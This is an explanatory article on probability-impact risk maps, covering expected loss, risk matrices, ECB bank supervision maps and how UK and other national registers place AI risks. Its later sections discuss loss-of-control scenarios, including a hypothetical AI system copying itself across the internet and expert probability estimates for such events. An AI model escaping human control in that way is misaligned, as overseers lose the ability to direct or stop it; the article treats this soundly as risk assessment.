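# Probability-impact risk maps for ranking AI risks over short horizons

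## What is a probability-impact risk map?

A probability-impact risk map is a chart that plots possible sources of harm by how likely they are on one axis and how much damage they would do on the other. Risks that are both likely and very damaging appear in the top right corner. Bank supervisors, governments and expert panels publish such maps, usually looking one to five years ahead, and use them to decide what deserves attention first. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on several of them, alongside wars, floods, pandemics and market crashes.

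The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment, is a typical example. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from river flooding to a failure of the national power grid. Each item has a horizon, the period to which its probability applies. A probability means very little without one, because almost any misfortune becomes likely over a long enough period. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster.

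A map is also published on a regular cycle and is meant to inform a decision. ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's large banks, produced its *Risk Assessment for 2019* as part of a yearly exercise that helps set supervisory priorities.

Bank supervisors distinguish between risk drivers and vulnerabilities. A risk driver is an event or development that could cause harm within the horizon, and a vulnerability is an existing weakness through which a risk driver causes harm. ECB Banking Supervision's *Assessment of risks and vulnerabilities for 2021* treats risk drivers as "shock-type events" that hurt banks through weaknesses already present in the banks or in the economy around them. If the company behind a popular AI model goes offline for a day, the outage is the risk driver, and a hospital's lack of any other way to process its records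 is the vulnerability. The same outage would do little harm to a hospital with a second supplier, so placing a risk on the impact axis always requires a judgement about vulnerabilities.

### Expected loss

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces nearly the same wording to an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The definition leaves open how to combine the two. The most straightforward way, according to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, is to multiply them and add up the results over all possible outcomes. The sum is the expected loss:

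Expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × its loss) + (probability of outcome 2 × its loss) + …

Suppose an outage has a 20% chance of costing €1 billion, which contributes €0.2 billion to the expected loss. A 1% chance of a much longer outage costing €15 billion adds another €0.15 billion, for a total of €0.35 billion. This figure is an average over everything that might happen, not the exact amount anyone will lose, and it puts very different dangers on one scale. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* ranks the country's top ten risks by expected loss in billions of francs a year. Pandemics and electric power shortages have by far the highest expected losses.

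### Free points and scored cells

Some maps plot each item as a free point. The ECB's map for 2019 placed a dozen risk drivers between "low" and "high" on both axes, with no numbers along either. A reader could see that one risk driver was more probable than another, but not by how much. Maps with free points can also use axes with units. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection plots accidents and natural hazards by expected frequency (once in so many years) and by total damage in billions of francs.

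A risk matrix is a risk map divided into cells, each with a score or colour that sets its priority. The British register uses five rows and five columns. The rows run from a probability below 0.2% to one above 25%, with boundaries at 1% and 5%, and the columns run from minor to catastrophic impact. Both axes are numbered 1 to 5. These numbers are ordinal, so they give the order of the steps but not the distances between them. For example, a probability score of 4 covers 5% to 25%, which is 25 times as high as the 0.2% to 1% covered by a score of 2, rather than twice as high.

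Cells make agreement easier, because experts who cannot settle on 8% or 15% may well agree on "between 5% and 25%". But they lose detail, both within a band and near its boundaries. Risks of 6% and 24% share a row, but a 26% risk falls in a different one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that when each band is ten times the last, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry suggests using error bars to show how uncertain an estimate is.

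The map also needs a rule for scoring each cell. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes the usual procedure, in which experts assign each item a row and a column, and someone then multiplies the row number by the column number, sometimes after weighting them. Wall found no stated reason for the weights in a US Army example. The product is not an expected loss, because the numbers are only ordinal. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the ranking errors that matrices are prone to.

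### Lines of equal expected loss

A 20% chance of losing €1 billion and a 2% chance of losing €10 billion both give an expected loss of €0.2 billion. On the map, all the points with this expected loss form a line. Points above and to the right of the line have a higher expected loss, and points below and to the left have a lower one.

The shape of the line depends on the axes. On ordinary axes, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, it is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. On a chart ten centimetres tall, with probability from 0 to 100% up the side, the 50% point is five centimetres up, but the 2% and 1% points are only two millimetres and one millimetre above the bottom edge. Most readers could not tell those two apart, although one is twice as probable as the other. Many of the risks that matter to a civil protection office would be this close to the bottom.

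Logarithmic axes spread the strip out. On them equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1% to 10% is as long as the step from 10% to 100%. Going from the €1 billion point to the €10 billion point means one step right (ten times the loss) and one step down (a tenth of the probability). The curve becomes a straight diagonal, because multiplication turns into addition:

log(probability) + log(loss) = log(expected loss)

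The line for €2 billion runs parallel to the line for €0.2 billion, one step further out. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues for logarithmic axes because they better separate hazards of very different sizes. Logarithmic axes also allow a more defensible way to score cells, which is to add the row and column numbers. If each band is ten times the last on both axes, the sum roughly tracks expected loss. One matrix from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, scores cells this way.

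Many people misread logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

Two items on the same line may not deserve equal concern, either. A government that could absorb a €1 billion loss but not a €10 billion one has good reason to worry more about the second. Wall objects more generally that probability and outcome are not enough to rank risks until the decision maker has said how bad each outcome would be. Gasiola and colleagues read the EU AI Act as putting severity first, with probability as a later check. On that reading, two items on the same line could be treated quite differently.

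### Placing three AI risk drivers

Suppose the government of a mid-sized European country wants a two-year map of AI risks. Its first list contains a widespread fraud wave, an outage at a widely used model provider (a company whose AI models other firms reach over the internet) and an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. Each entry needs a precise definition before it can go on the map. For example, nobody can say how likely a fraud wave is without deciding what would count as one. The table gives each entry a definition and a position on the map, using invented figures. The deadline is 31 December 2028, and the loss is the average damage if the event happens.

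| Risk driver | Event and threshold of harm | Who is harmed | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave | Criminals using AI-generated voices, video or text steal at least €1 billion within twelve months | Individuals and small firms in the country | 50% | €2 billion | €1 billion |
| Provider outage | One provider's models are unavailable to at least 10,000 business customers for 24 hours or more | Those businesses and their clients in the country | 20% | €1 billion | €0.2 billion |
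| Grid attack | Attackers use AI to break into control systems and cut power to at least a million homes for 24 hours or more | Households, firms and public services in the country | 2% | €10 billion | €0.2 billion |

On logarithmic axes, the outage and the grid attack lie on the same diagonal, and the fraud wave lies above it. These positions depend on the definitions used.

The way an event is defined can affect its place on the map more than experts' knowledge of AI does. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so during the year. If each interaction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a million interactions is 63%. Both figures are correct, but they belong at opposite ends of the probability axis. The map's makers also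 have to state beforehand what counts as "AI-enabled". For example, an attack probably should not count if the attacker used a chatbot only to correct the grammar of an email.

The threshold for counting an event affects both its probability and its impact. Almost every online service fails for a few minutes at some point in two years, so an "outage" of any length would sit near 100% probability and close to zero impact. Raising the threshold from one day to three moves the point towards lower probability and higher loss. Official sources differ greatly in how precisely they define events. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, an earlier British risk register described a cyber attack that brings down the whole electricity transmission system, so that every customer without a backup generator loses power at once. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines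 a global risk as anything that would harm a "significant proportion" of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, so two experts asked about such a risk could have quite different events in mind.

An item's position on the map also depends on whose losses count. Money that a fraudster steals is a loss to the victim, but part of it stays in the economy, so a finance ministry and a consumer agency might put the same fraud wave in different places. Splitting an item can also change its position. If the map's makers list voice fraud, investment fraud and invoice fraud separately, each looks smaller than the whole, a distortion that the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". Gasiola and colleagues note that money is not a natural measure for some harms, such as those to freedom of expression or the rule of law, and suggest rating their severity on ordinal scales. The British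 register scores impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and security, and the most severe consequences drive the score.

A later deadline raises the probability. A risk driver with a 10% chance each year has a 19% chance over two years and a 41% chance over five, if the years are independent. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines probability as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, so the length of that period can change a score on the British matrix. If malicious and accidental outages each had a 6% chance per year, a malicious outage would have a 12% chance over its two-year horizon and score 4, while an accidental outage would have a 27% chance over five years and score 5.

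Malicious acts raise a further difficulty because attackers choose when to act. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* puts malicious hazards in a separate matrix that uses a plausibility index instead of a frequency. This reflects the limits of what anyone can know, but multiplying the index by a loss in francs doesn't give an expected loss. Many AI risks, malicious or not, also have little data behind them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that past cases are scarce or absent for improbable, severe harms, and that structured expert judgement may have to fill the gap, although its limits for advanced AI remain underexplored.

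### How accurate a map needs to be

Such weak numbers are often good enough to start a discussion, though they may not be for other uses. Sutherland and colleagues describe risk managers who use a matrix to prompt thinking about what might happen and how they could respond. If one official puts the grid attack at 2% and another at 20%, discussing the disagreement is useful because both have to re-examine their assumptions about attackers and defences. For this purpose, leaving a risk off the map does more damage than misplacing it.

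Informing the public takes more care, because readers cannot question the people who placed the points. The chart's design affects whether readers compare the risks roughly correctly. In an experiment with 1,273 people in the UK, Sutherland and colleagues labelled the five steps of each axis either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Everyone learned that each step was five times the last. People with the second set of labels scored 10.4 out of 18 on questions that compared risks, while the others scored 7.6. That is a large improvement, but even the better group got more than two in five questions wrong. Colour can mislead too. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied risk communication, found that coloured cells biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most prone to this bias.

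Allocating resources is the most demanding use of a map. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for a coarse first sift and warns against relying on them alone for complex or high-consequence issues. A budget decision also depends on how much each countermeasure would reduce the risk and what it would cost, which a risk's position on the map doesn't show. Suppose the government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Backup contracts would halve the 20% chance of the provider outage, which lowers the expected loss by €100 million. Stronger defences would cut the chance of the grid attack by a quarter. The British matrix places chances of 1.2% and 4.8% in the same row, but the better programme depends on which is correct. At 1.2%, the defences lower the expected loss by €30 million, so the backup contracts are the better buy. At 4.8%, the defences lower it by €120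 million and are the better buy.

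## How does a bank supervisor build a risk map and use it to set priorities?

ECB Banking Supervision redrew its risk map every year, and the editions for 2018 to 2021 show how supervisors make such a chart and which parts of it they later changed. Its official name was the SSM Risk Map, after the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which consists of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries. The map helped the ECB decide where to look first, because it cannot examine everything at every bank it supervises each year. It directly supervises 108 banks, according to newmoney's *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM* (2026).

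### From expert judgement to a chart

The ECB's *Risk assessment for 2020* lists its Joint Supervisory Teams as contributors. Each team consists of ECB and national staff who follow one large bank and see its problems at first hand. Other ECB units that compare banks or monitor the financial system as a whole also contributed, and supervisors talked to banks and other authorities. Banks know their own business best, but they also have an interest in which problems a supervisor pursues.

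The contributors judged how likely each risk driver was to hurt banks over the next two to three years, and how severe the harm would be. This horizon suits supervisors because a recession can take a year or more to show up as unpaid loans, while a much longer horizon would be little help in deciding which inspections to plan now. The map focused on dangers to individual banks. ECB Banking Supervision referred readers to a separate publication, the *Financial Stability Review*, for threats to the financial system as a whole.

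The last step was to place each driver on the map's two unnumbered axes. According to the ECB's *Mapping the key risks to euro area banks for 2018*, the map reflected the judgement of supervision experts. Because the axes had no units, an outsider could not draw a line of equal expected loss, or tell whether a likely but mild driver ranked above an unlikely but severe one. The 2019 and 2020 editions name the three "most prominent" drivers and list the others after them, but give no rule for deriving prominence from probability and impact.

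There is a defence of this vagueness. Nobody had good data on the probability of a no-deal Brexit, for example, and a printed 15% would have looked more precise than it was. The cost is that outsiders could hardly check the map against later events, except by asking whether something was on the list at all. (A pandemic was not on the list for 2020.)

Each dot also represented the whole euro area, which could mislead readers about individual banks. Non-performing loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying or probably won't repay in full, were a serious problem at some banks and a minor one at others. The maps for 2018 and 2020 therefore included a note that this risk driver applied only to banks with high levels of such loans.

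### Four editions compared

| Edition | Main concerns | Notable feature of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Low interest rates; non-performing loans | A note limits the entry on non-performing loans to banks with many of them |
| 2019 | Geopolitical uncertainties; non-performing loans; cybercrime and IT disruptions | The entry on market repricing absorbs the one on the solvency of clearing houses |
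| 2020 | Euro area economy, politics and debt; business model sustainability; cybercrime and IT deficiencies | A footnote describes climate risk as more relevant beyond three years |
| 2021 | The pandemic and the uncertain economic outlook | Drivers are "shock-type events"; a separate table lists vulnerabilities; white dots mark drivers likely to grow strongly over five years |

Some of the movement between editions reflected real changes in the economy. In its 2019 edition, ECB Banking Supervision reported that risks from euro area economic and fiscal conditions had decreased substantially. A year later, growth forecasts had worsened, and the most prominent risk driver included the economy.

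Other changes in rank owed at least as much to how supervisors drew up the list as to changes in the risks themselves. Geopolitical uncertainties ranked first for 2019. For 2020, they tied for ninth out of eleven with the global economic outlook, even though the ECB described them in that edition as "high and rising". The 2019 entry had included Brexit and political trouble inside the euro area. For 2020, Brexit had its own entry, and euro area politics had moved into the top-ranked entry.

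Merging entries had the opposite effect. Low interest rates, structural business challenges and competition from non-banks were three separate drivers for 2019, and none of them made the top three. The 2020 edition discussed all of these pressures under "business model sustainability", which came second. This is a real example of the accident splitting problem described in the previous section. Anyone comparing positions across two editions has to compare the definitions first.

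Merging entries can also hide differences in severity. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and guarantee their trades. ECB Banking Supervision thought that a sharp fall in asset prices could threaten their solvency only in an extreme case, if it coincided with other major events. After the merger, a single dot represented both an ordinary market fall and this much rarer threat to clearing houses.

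### Risks that outlast the horizon

Climate change fitted poorly on a map that looked two to three years ahead. In the 2019 edition, ECB Banking Supervision wrote that climate-related risks posed no short-term threat to financial stability, although floods and a shift away from fossil fuels could still hurt banks indirectly. A bank that grants a twenty-year mortgage on a riverside house will carry the flood risk long after the period the map covers, but a supervisor can influence the lending decision now.

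The 2020 edition addressed this in a footnote. The ECB gave no reason for adding it, but probably wanted to keep readers from thinking climate risk didn't matter because it was low on the map. In the text, the ECB still told banks to build climate risk into their risk management.

The 2021 edition added white dots, which extended the idea to any driver. A dot's position still described the next two to three years, while a white fill meant that supervisors expected the driver to increase strongly over five years. The map could therefore show a growing danger without exaggerating how soon it would arrive, but it did not show how large the increase might be or whether probability, impact or both would rise.

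### Separating shocks from weaknesses

A more basic problem with the 2020 map was that some of its "drivers" were existing conditions rather than events. The ECB reported that over half of the banks were already earning a return below their estimated cost of equity, roughly the return shareholders require. It makes little sense to ask how likely weak profits are over the next three years if most banks have them now. "Cybercrime and IT deficiencies" combined an attack, which may or may not happen, with outdated computer systems already in place.

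The 2021 edition addressed this by keeping only the shocks on the map and listing the vulnerabilities in a table below it. ECB Banking Supervision divided the vulnerabilities into internal ones, which banks could fix themselves, and external ones, which lay in their environment. A bank can replace an obsolete payment system, for instance, but it can't do much about a country's high private debt.

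In practice, drivers and vulnerabilities were not separated as clearly as the definitions suggest. Non-performing loans still appeared on the map, although they usually result from a shock such as a recession. ECB Banking Supervision also warned that drivers and vulnerabilities could trigger or reinforce one another. A recession produces bad loans, and a bank with many of them may cut its lending and deepen the recession.

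### Why the 2021 priorities followed the vulnerabilities

Supervisors chose four priorities for 2021: credit risk management, capital strength, business model sustainability and governance. The pandemic dominated that year's risk map. A bank supervisor cannot prevent a pandemic, but it can make banks better able to survive one, and each priority targeted a weakness in banks that would have made the damage worse.

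Credit risk management mattered because government support was keeping many struggling borrowers afloat. ECB Banking Supervision expected loans to deteriorate and wanted banks to recognise the losses early. Capital strength mattered because the government support would end, perhaps abruptly, and banks would need enough capital to absorb the losses from a jump in bad loans.

The other two weaknesses were older than the pandemic. Banks already had overcapacity and high costs, and their return on equity fell close to zero in the first half of 2020. Many also struggled to collect accurate data on their own risks, which made it harder for managers to see how the pandemic was affecting their loans. These problems led to the priorities on business models and governance.

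ECB Banking Supervision stated that vulnerabilities had shaped the priority areas. Its treatment of cybercrime is consistent with this, because a high position on the map was not enough to make a risk a priority. Cybercrime was among the three most prominent drivers for 2019 and 2020, and the 2021 edition reported that cyber threats were rising. Yet it was not one of the four priorities and appeared only in a list of further topics for supervisory attention.

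The shock still mattered because it determined which weaknesses were urgent. Poor data systems deserve attention in any year, but a supervisor with limited staff had more reason to tackle them when banks needed to find out quickly which borrowers were in trouble.

### What replaced the chart

The ECB dropped the two-axis chart some time between the 2021 edition and December 2024. The main figure in its *Supervisory priorities 2025-27* (2024) shows priorities and vulnerabilities instead. *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) has a similar figure, with no axis for probability or impact. It links each priority to the vulnerabilities that banks should fix over three years, and each vulnerability to a broad category of risk.

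The new figure is probably more useful for a bank, because it shows what the supervisor wants done. But outsiders lost the only picture of how likely the ECB thought different shocks were. The text still discusses probability, but only in very general terms. In the 2026-28 edition, for example, the ECB called the likelihood of extreme events "unprecedently high" without giving a number or saying which events it meant. RTÉ's *Europe's banks face 'unprecedentedly high' risk of shocks, ECB warns* reports that the ECB also planned a reverse stress test, in which banks devise the scenarios that would cause a given loss of capital.

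It is now easier to see how the ECB turns priorities into action than it was to see how it turned its risk map into priorities. The ECB's Supervisory Board sets the priorities, and staff choose reviews that cover many banks at once. Each Joint Supervisory Team then writes an examination programme for its own bank, judging how relevant each risk is given the bank's vulnerabilities. The ECB sends these programmes to the banks at the start of each yearly cycle.

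For example, a supervisor needs to examine backup arrangements more closely at a bank that runs all its payments on one cloud provider than at a bank that can switch suppliers within an hour. A single dot for the whole euro area would not show this difference.

When inspections and reviews find problems, banks must correct them by an agreed deadline. If a bank does not, the ECB can impose binding measures and, eventually, sanctions. Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures, which require improvements rather than extra capital, on 78 banks in 2026.

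### AI in the priorities for 2026-28

The ECB's two priorities for 2026-28 are resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, and operational resilience, meaning a bank's ability to keep its services running. The five objectives under them concern lending standards, capital rules, climate and nature, operational risk, and the quality of risk data. Separate from these objectives, the ECB has a "medium to long-term" strategy for AI, under which it asks banks to have sound plans, governance and controls for digital technology, and for AI in particular.

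The ECB's plans reflected the difference in urgency. It scheduled two inspection campaigns on cybersecurity and outside suppliers, along with tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. For AI, it planned workshops on generative AI with selected banks, and cooperation with the European Banking Authority and the bodies that enforce the EU AI Act. In other words, supervisors were still learning how banks used AI and had not yet decided what to require of them.

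Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in a January 2026 interview that around 90% of the banks it supervises already used AI, according to Debrecen Sun's *Overview* (2026). Banks use it for tasks such as scoring loan applicants and detecting fraud. The same tool could be harmless in one bank and a serious weakness in another, depending on how much the bank relies on it and whether anyone checks the results.

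The 2026-28 document treats AI mainly as a possible vulnerability inside banks. The ECB warned that a bank that underestimates the security risks of an AI application could introduce critical weaknesses into its systems. It also noted that banks depend heavily on a handful of technology suppliers, many outside the EU. The document gave much less attention to how attackers might use AI, which became the urgent problem first.

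### Acting between annual editions

On 7 July 2026, about eight months after the ECB published those priorities, Buch wrote to the chief executives of all the banks it directly supervises. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) explains that she wrote because the newest AI models could find software flaws and write working code to exploit them at unprecedented speed, so banks would have less time to repair a flaw before someone used it. The ECB called this a lasting change in the threat and told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October.

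According to Mondaq, the ECB regarded this as AI increasing the speed and scale of cyber attacks that banks already faced, rather than as a new category of risk. The old map would most naturally have shown this by moving the dot for cybercrime up and to the right, since a separate dot for "AI" would have counted part of the same danger twice.

A map can show that cyber risk has increased, but supervisors still have to decide what to postpone, as the letter also shows. To make room for the action plans, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, Thomas Murray (2026) reports.

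Other European authorities also acted outside the ECB's annual cycle. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole EU financial system, published a warning about systemic cyber risks from these models on the same day as the letter. In 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a joint statement (JC 2026 25). PwC Plus' *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026) summarises it as a call for a consistent, risk-based approach across all financial sectors to the technology risks of frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

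Supervisors have a practical reason to work across sectors. A bank, an insurer and a stock exchange may all run the same software, so an AI model that finds a flaw in it threatens all of them at once. The ECB can write to the banks it supervises, but it has no similar authority over the insurer or the exchange.

According to the ECB's *Priorities & risks*, the ECB can adjust its priorities "at any time" if risks change. It didn't have to change direction in this case, because cybersecurity was already a priority and inspections were planned. The ECB had identified the right vulnerability in its annual document but had written little there about the development that would make it urgent.

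### The priorities for 2027-29

The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on 19 November. The two main priorities are similar to the previous year's, according to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026), but supervisors will now assess how banks respond to AI-based cyber threats. ANSA's *Bce, fra le priorità la preparazione delle banche a minacce cyber* adds that supervisors will carry out targeted checks of banks' dependence on cloud providers. At least part of the work on AI has therefore moved from the long-term strategy into the ordinary supervisory programme.

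AI can also create risks for banks through their lending. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, supervisors warned that rising debt among AI-related firms could eventually spill over to banks. This risk has little to do with how well a bank controls its own AI tools, since a bank that uses no AI could still lose money if it had lent heavily to a company building data centres.

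A single dot for "AI" would be hard to act on, because different AI risks need different remedies. A bank that relies too much on one AI supplier needs an alternative, and a bank exposed to AI-assisted attackers needs to repair its software faster. A bank whose risk comes from loans to AI companies may need to lend them less or hold more capital against losses.

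## Where do national and international risk maps place AI?

Governments and international panels look at AI more broadly than bank supervisors do, and three of their current maps place it very differently. The UK government's national risk matrix has no separate point for AI. In *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put an AI-enabled cyberattack among the top-priority threats to the United States. The World Economic Forum ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 global risks over two years, but 5th over ten.

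| Map | Horizon | What the ratings measure | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | Two years for malicious acts, five for accidents and natural hazards | Probability and impact of a worst-case scenario | No entry of its own, but a cause of other entries |
| Council on Foreign Relations survey for 2026 | Twelve months | Likelihood of an event and its impact on US interests | An AI-enabled cyberattack has moderate likelihood and high impact |
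| World Economic Forum 2026 | Two years and ten years | Severity | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |

Much of the disagreement comes from how mapmakers treat AI. They can define a harmful AI event, rate it and plot it as a point on the map. They can also treat AI as a cause that moves other points, for example by making cyber attacks more likely. Or they can leave AI off the map because they consider it a gradual trend that doesn't suit their method.

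### How the UK scores a scenario

Each point on the British matrix represents a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk once officials exclude highly unlikely variants. The department responsible for a risk writes its scenario. Under official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments were to choose a "challenging yet plausible" case and support it with background information. The river flood scenario, for example, involves two weeks of flooding in a large urban area and several weeks without electricity or telecommunications.

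The probability applies only to this scenario. Some river in the UK floods almost every year, but the government puts the chance of this disaster at 1% to 5% over five years. The choice of scenario also affects what planners prepare for. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19, they began to use a more varied set of scenarios.

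According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), the highest of the matrix's five probability bands starts at only 25% because everything in the assessment is relatively unlikely. This makes the verbal labels easy to misread. The government's 2026 guide describes a 5–25% chance of a pandemic as "high", while British intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely". That probability is high compared with the other entries, but it still leaves at least a 75% chance of no pandemic within the five years assessed.

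For malicious acts, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a percentage. AI can affect at least capability and vulnerability. It can give a mediocre hacker better tools, and an organisation that connects an AI system to its records gives attackers a new target.

The seven impact dimensions are human welfare, essential services, security, public behaviour, the economy, the environment and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one overall score. For example, a scenario with 41 to 200 deaths scores 3 for fatalities, and one with more than 1,000 scores 5. The scale for economic cost runs from millions of pounds to tens of billions.

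### AI behind the new risks of July 2026

The government added seven risks to the register in July 2026. Its guide names four that concern digital systems:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", such as the CrowdStrike outage that hit airlines and public services around the world in July 2024

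The remaining three are interference in democracy, major problems in the criminal justice system, and an accident that damages the country's main gas pipelines. Defence Online, reporting the government's announcement, also counts a cyber attack on police systems among the seven. The guide doesn't list that attack separately, but it may be part of the criminal justice entry.

In the seven entries, AI is mainly a tool that can automate attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. None of the entries is a failure of AI itself. International Business Times UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that ministers linked the new cyber entries to AI tools becoming more sophisticated and more available. The entry on democratic interference covers a worsening online information space, to which AI-generated disinformation could contribute. The guide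 doesn't link the gas entry to AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives attacks on data, water and police systems each a probability of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The government is much less certain about a digital outage. Its estimates run from 1% to over 25% for probability and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, covering three of the five bands on each axis.

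These scores don't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Suppose AI doubled the chance of an attack on a water company from 6% to 12%. The attack would stay in the 5–25% band, so its position on the matrix would not change. A rise from 15% to 30%, also a doubling, would move it up one band.

Grouping can hide AI's influence too. The 2025 matrix combined several scenarios into a single point, "cyber attacks on infrastructure", placed at their average score to protect sensitive details. If there were eight scenarios and AI raised the likelihood score of one by a full step, the average would rise by only an eighth of a step.

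The government does look for such effects internally. At every update, departments must provide evidence of how AI and other long-term risks interact with the emergencies they assess. To know what AI contributes, readers would need to see that evidence, or two estimates for the same attack, one with current AI tools and one without.

### Why AI itself is not on the matrix

The 2025 register described AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix shows only "acute" risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, so it leaves out AI along with other chronic risks. Chronic risks last appeared in the 2020 edition, and Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* reported that climate change had also been dropped.

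The policy of classing AI as a chronic risk has outlasted a change of government. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition was the first to mention AI. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 edition, which kept that classification.

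The government keeps chronic risks separate because emergency planners find the register easier to use without them, and because probability-impact scoring works less well for chronic risks. For instance, the likelihood of "job losses from AI" over five years is hard to estimate because some losses may already have happened and the event has no obvious starting point. The ECB had a similar difficulty with weak bank profits on its 2020 map.

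The UK government covers 26 chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry on AI concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. In the short term, officials expect that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust and that easier access to models could help less sophisticated attackers. Their longer-term uncertainties include how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. A diagram links AI to fraud, organised crime, cyber attacks and biological weapons.

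The entry contains no probability or impact score. A minister can use it to think through how AI might affect schools or the police, but not to decide whether AI deserves more money than flood defences.

The chronic label also suits some AI harms much better than others. A slow loss of jobs is a continuous challenge. But if a company suddenly lost control of an AI system that was copying itself across the internet, that would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which fits the government's definition of an acute risk. The 2025 register notes that advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks.

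### Could loss of control go on the British matrix?

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include "loss of control" scenarios, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He said that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk and that the science ministry keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

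So part of the government considers loss of control specific enough to write scenarios about. The answer did not include the science ministry's view of how likely or severe those scenarios are. A week later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer from that ministry, Kanishka Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of loss of control seriously. It was not among the seven risks added in July.

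The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian exercise in which 64 experts in AI and governance applied the British method to five AI threats. They estimated a 10–20% chance that loss of control would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. The researchers concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic on the British matrix in both probability and consequences.

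This comparison is uncertain, partly because the two sources rate harms of different severity. "Moderate" harm began at just over nine deaths or $20 million in costs, roughly the second of the five British impact levels. The British pandemic entry, by contrast, gives the probability of a catastrophic scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. The chance of a catastrophic loss of control can't be higher than the chance of one that kills at least ten people, and it may be much lower. Experts in AI may also give AI threats higher ratings than a mixed panel would.

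The experts' top priority was AI that gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyber attacks. They gave this a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. The UK assesses malicious acts over two years. If the danger stayed constant over time, the two-year probability would be about 18–24%, which falls in the second-highest British band, while the five-year figure would fall in the highest.

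The exercise shows that loss of control can be placed on a matrix if someone defines the event and is willing to estimate it. The estimate may not be good enough to guide spending, but the absence of loss of control from the British matrix is not evidence that its probability is low.

### An AI event on a twelve-month map

The Council on Foreign Relations rates specific events, one of which involves AI. In October 2025 its staff used social media to collect suggestions of possible conflicts, then narrowed them down, with help from the Council's regional experts, to 30 that seemed plausible for 2026. In November they sent the list to about 15,000 officials, foreign policy experts and academics. About 620 of them replied, or roughly 4%, and they may not be typical of the rest.

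Respondents judged the likelihood of each event and its impact on US interests. The Council then placed the events on a three-by-three matrix and sorted the cells into three priority tiers. The AI event was a "highly disruptive" AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the United States, by a state or anyone else. Respondents rated its likelihood as moderate and its impact as high, which put it in the same cell as a severe crisis over Taiwan and armed clashes between Russia and NATO countries.

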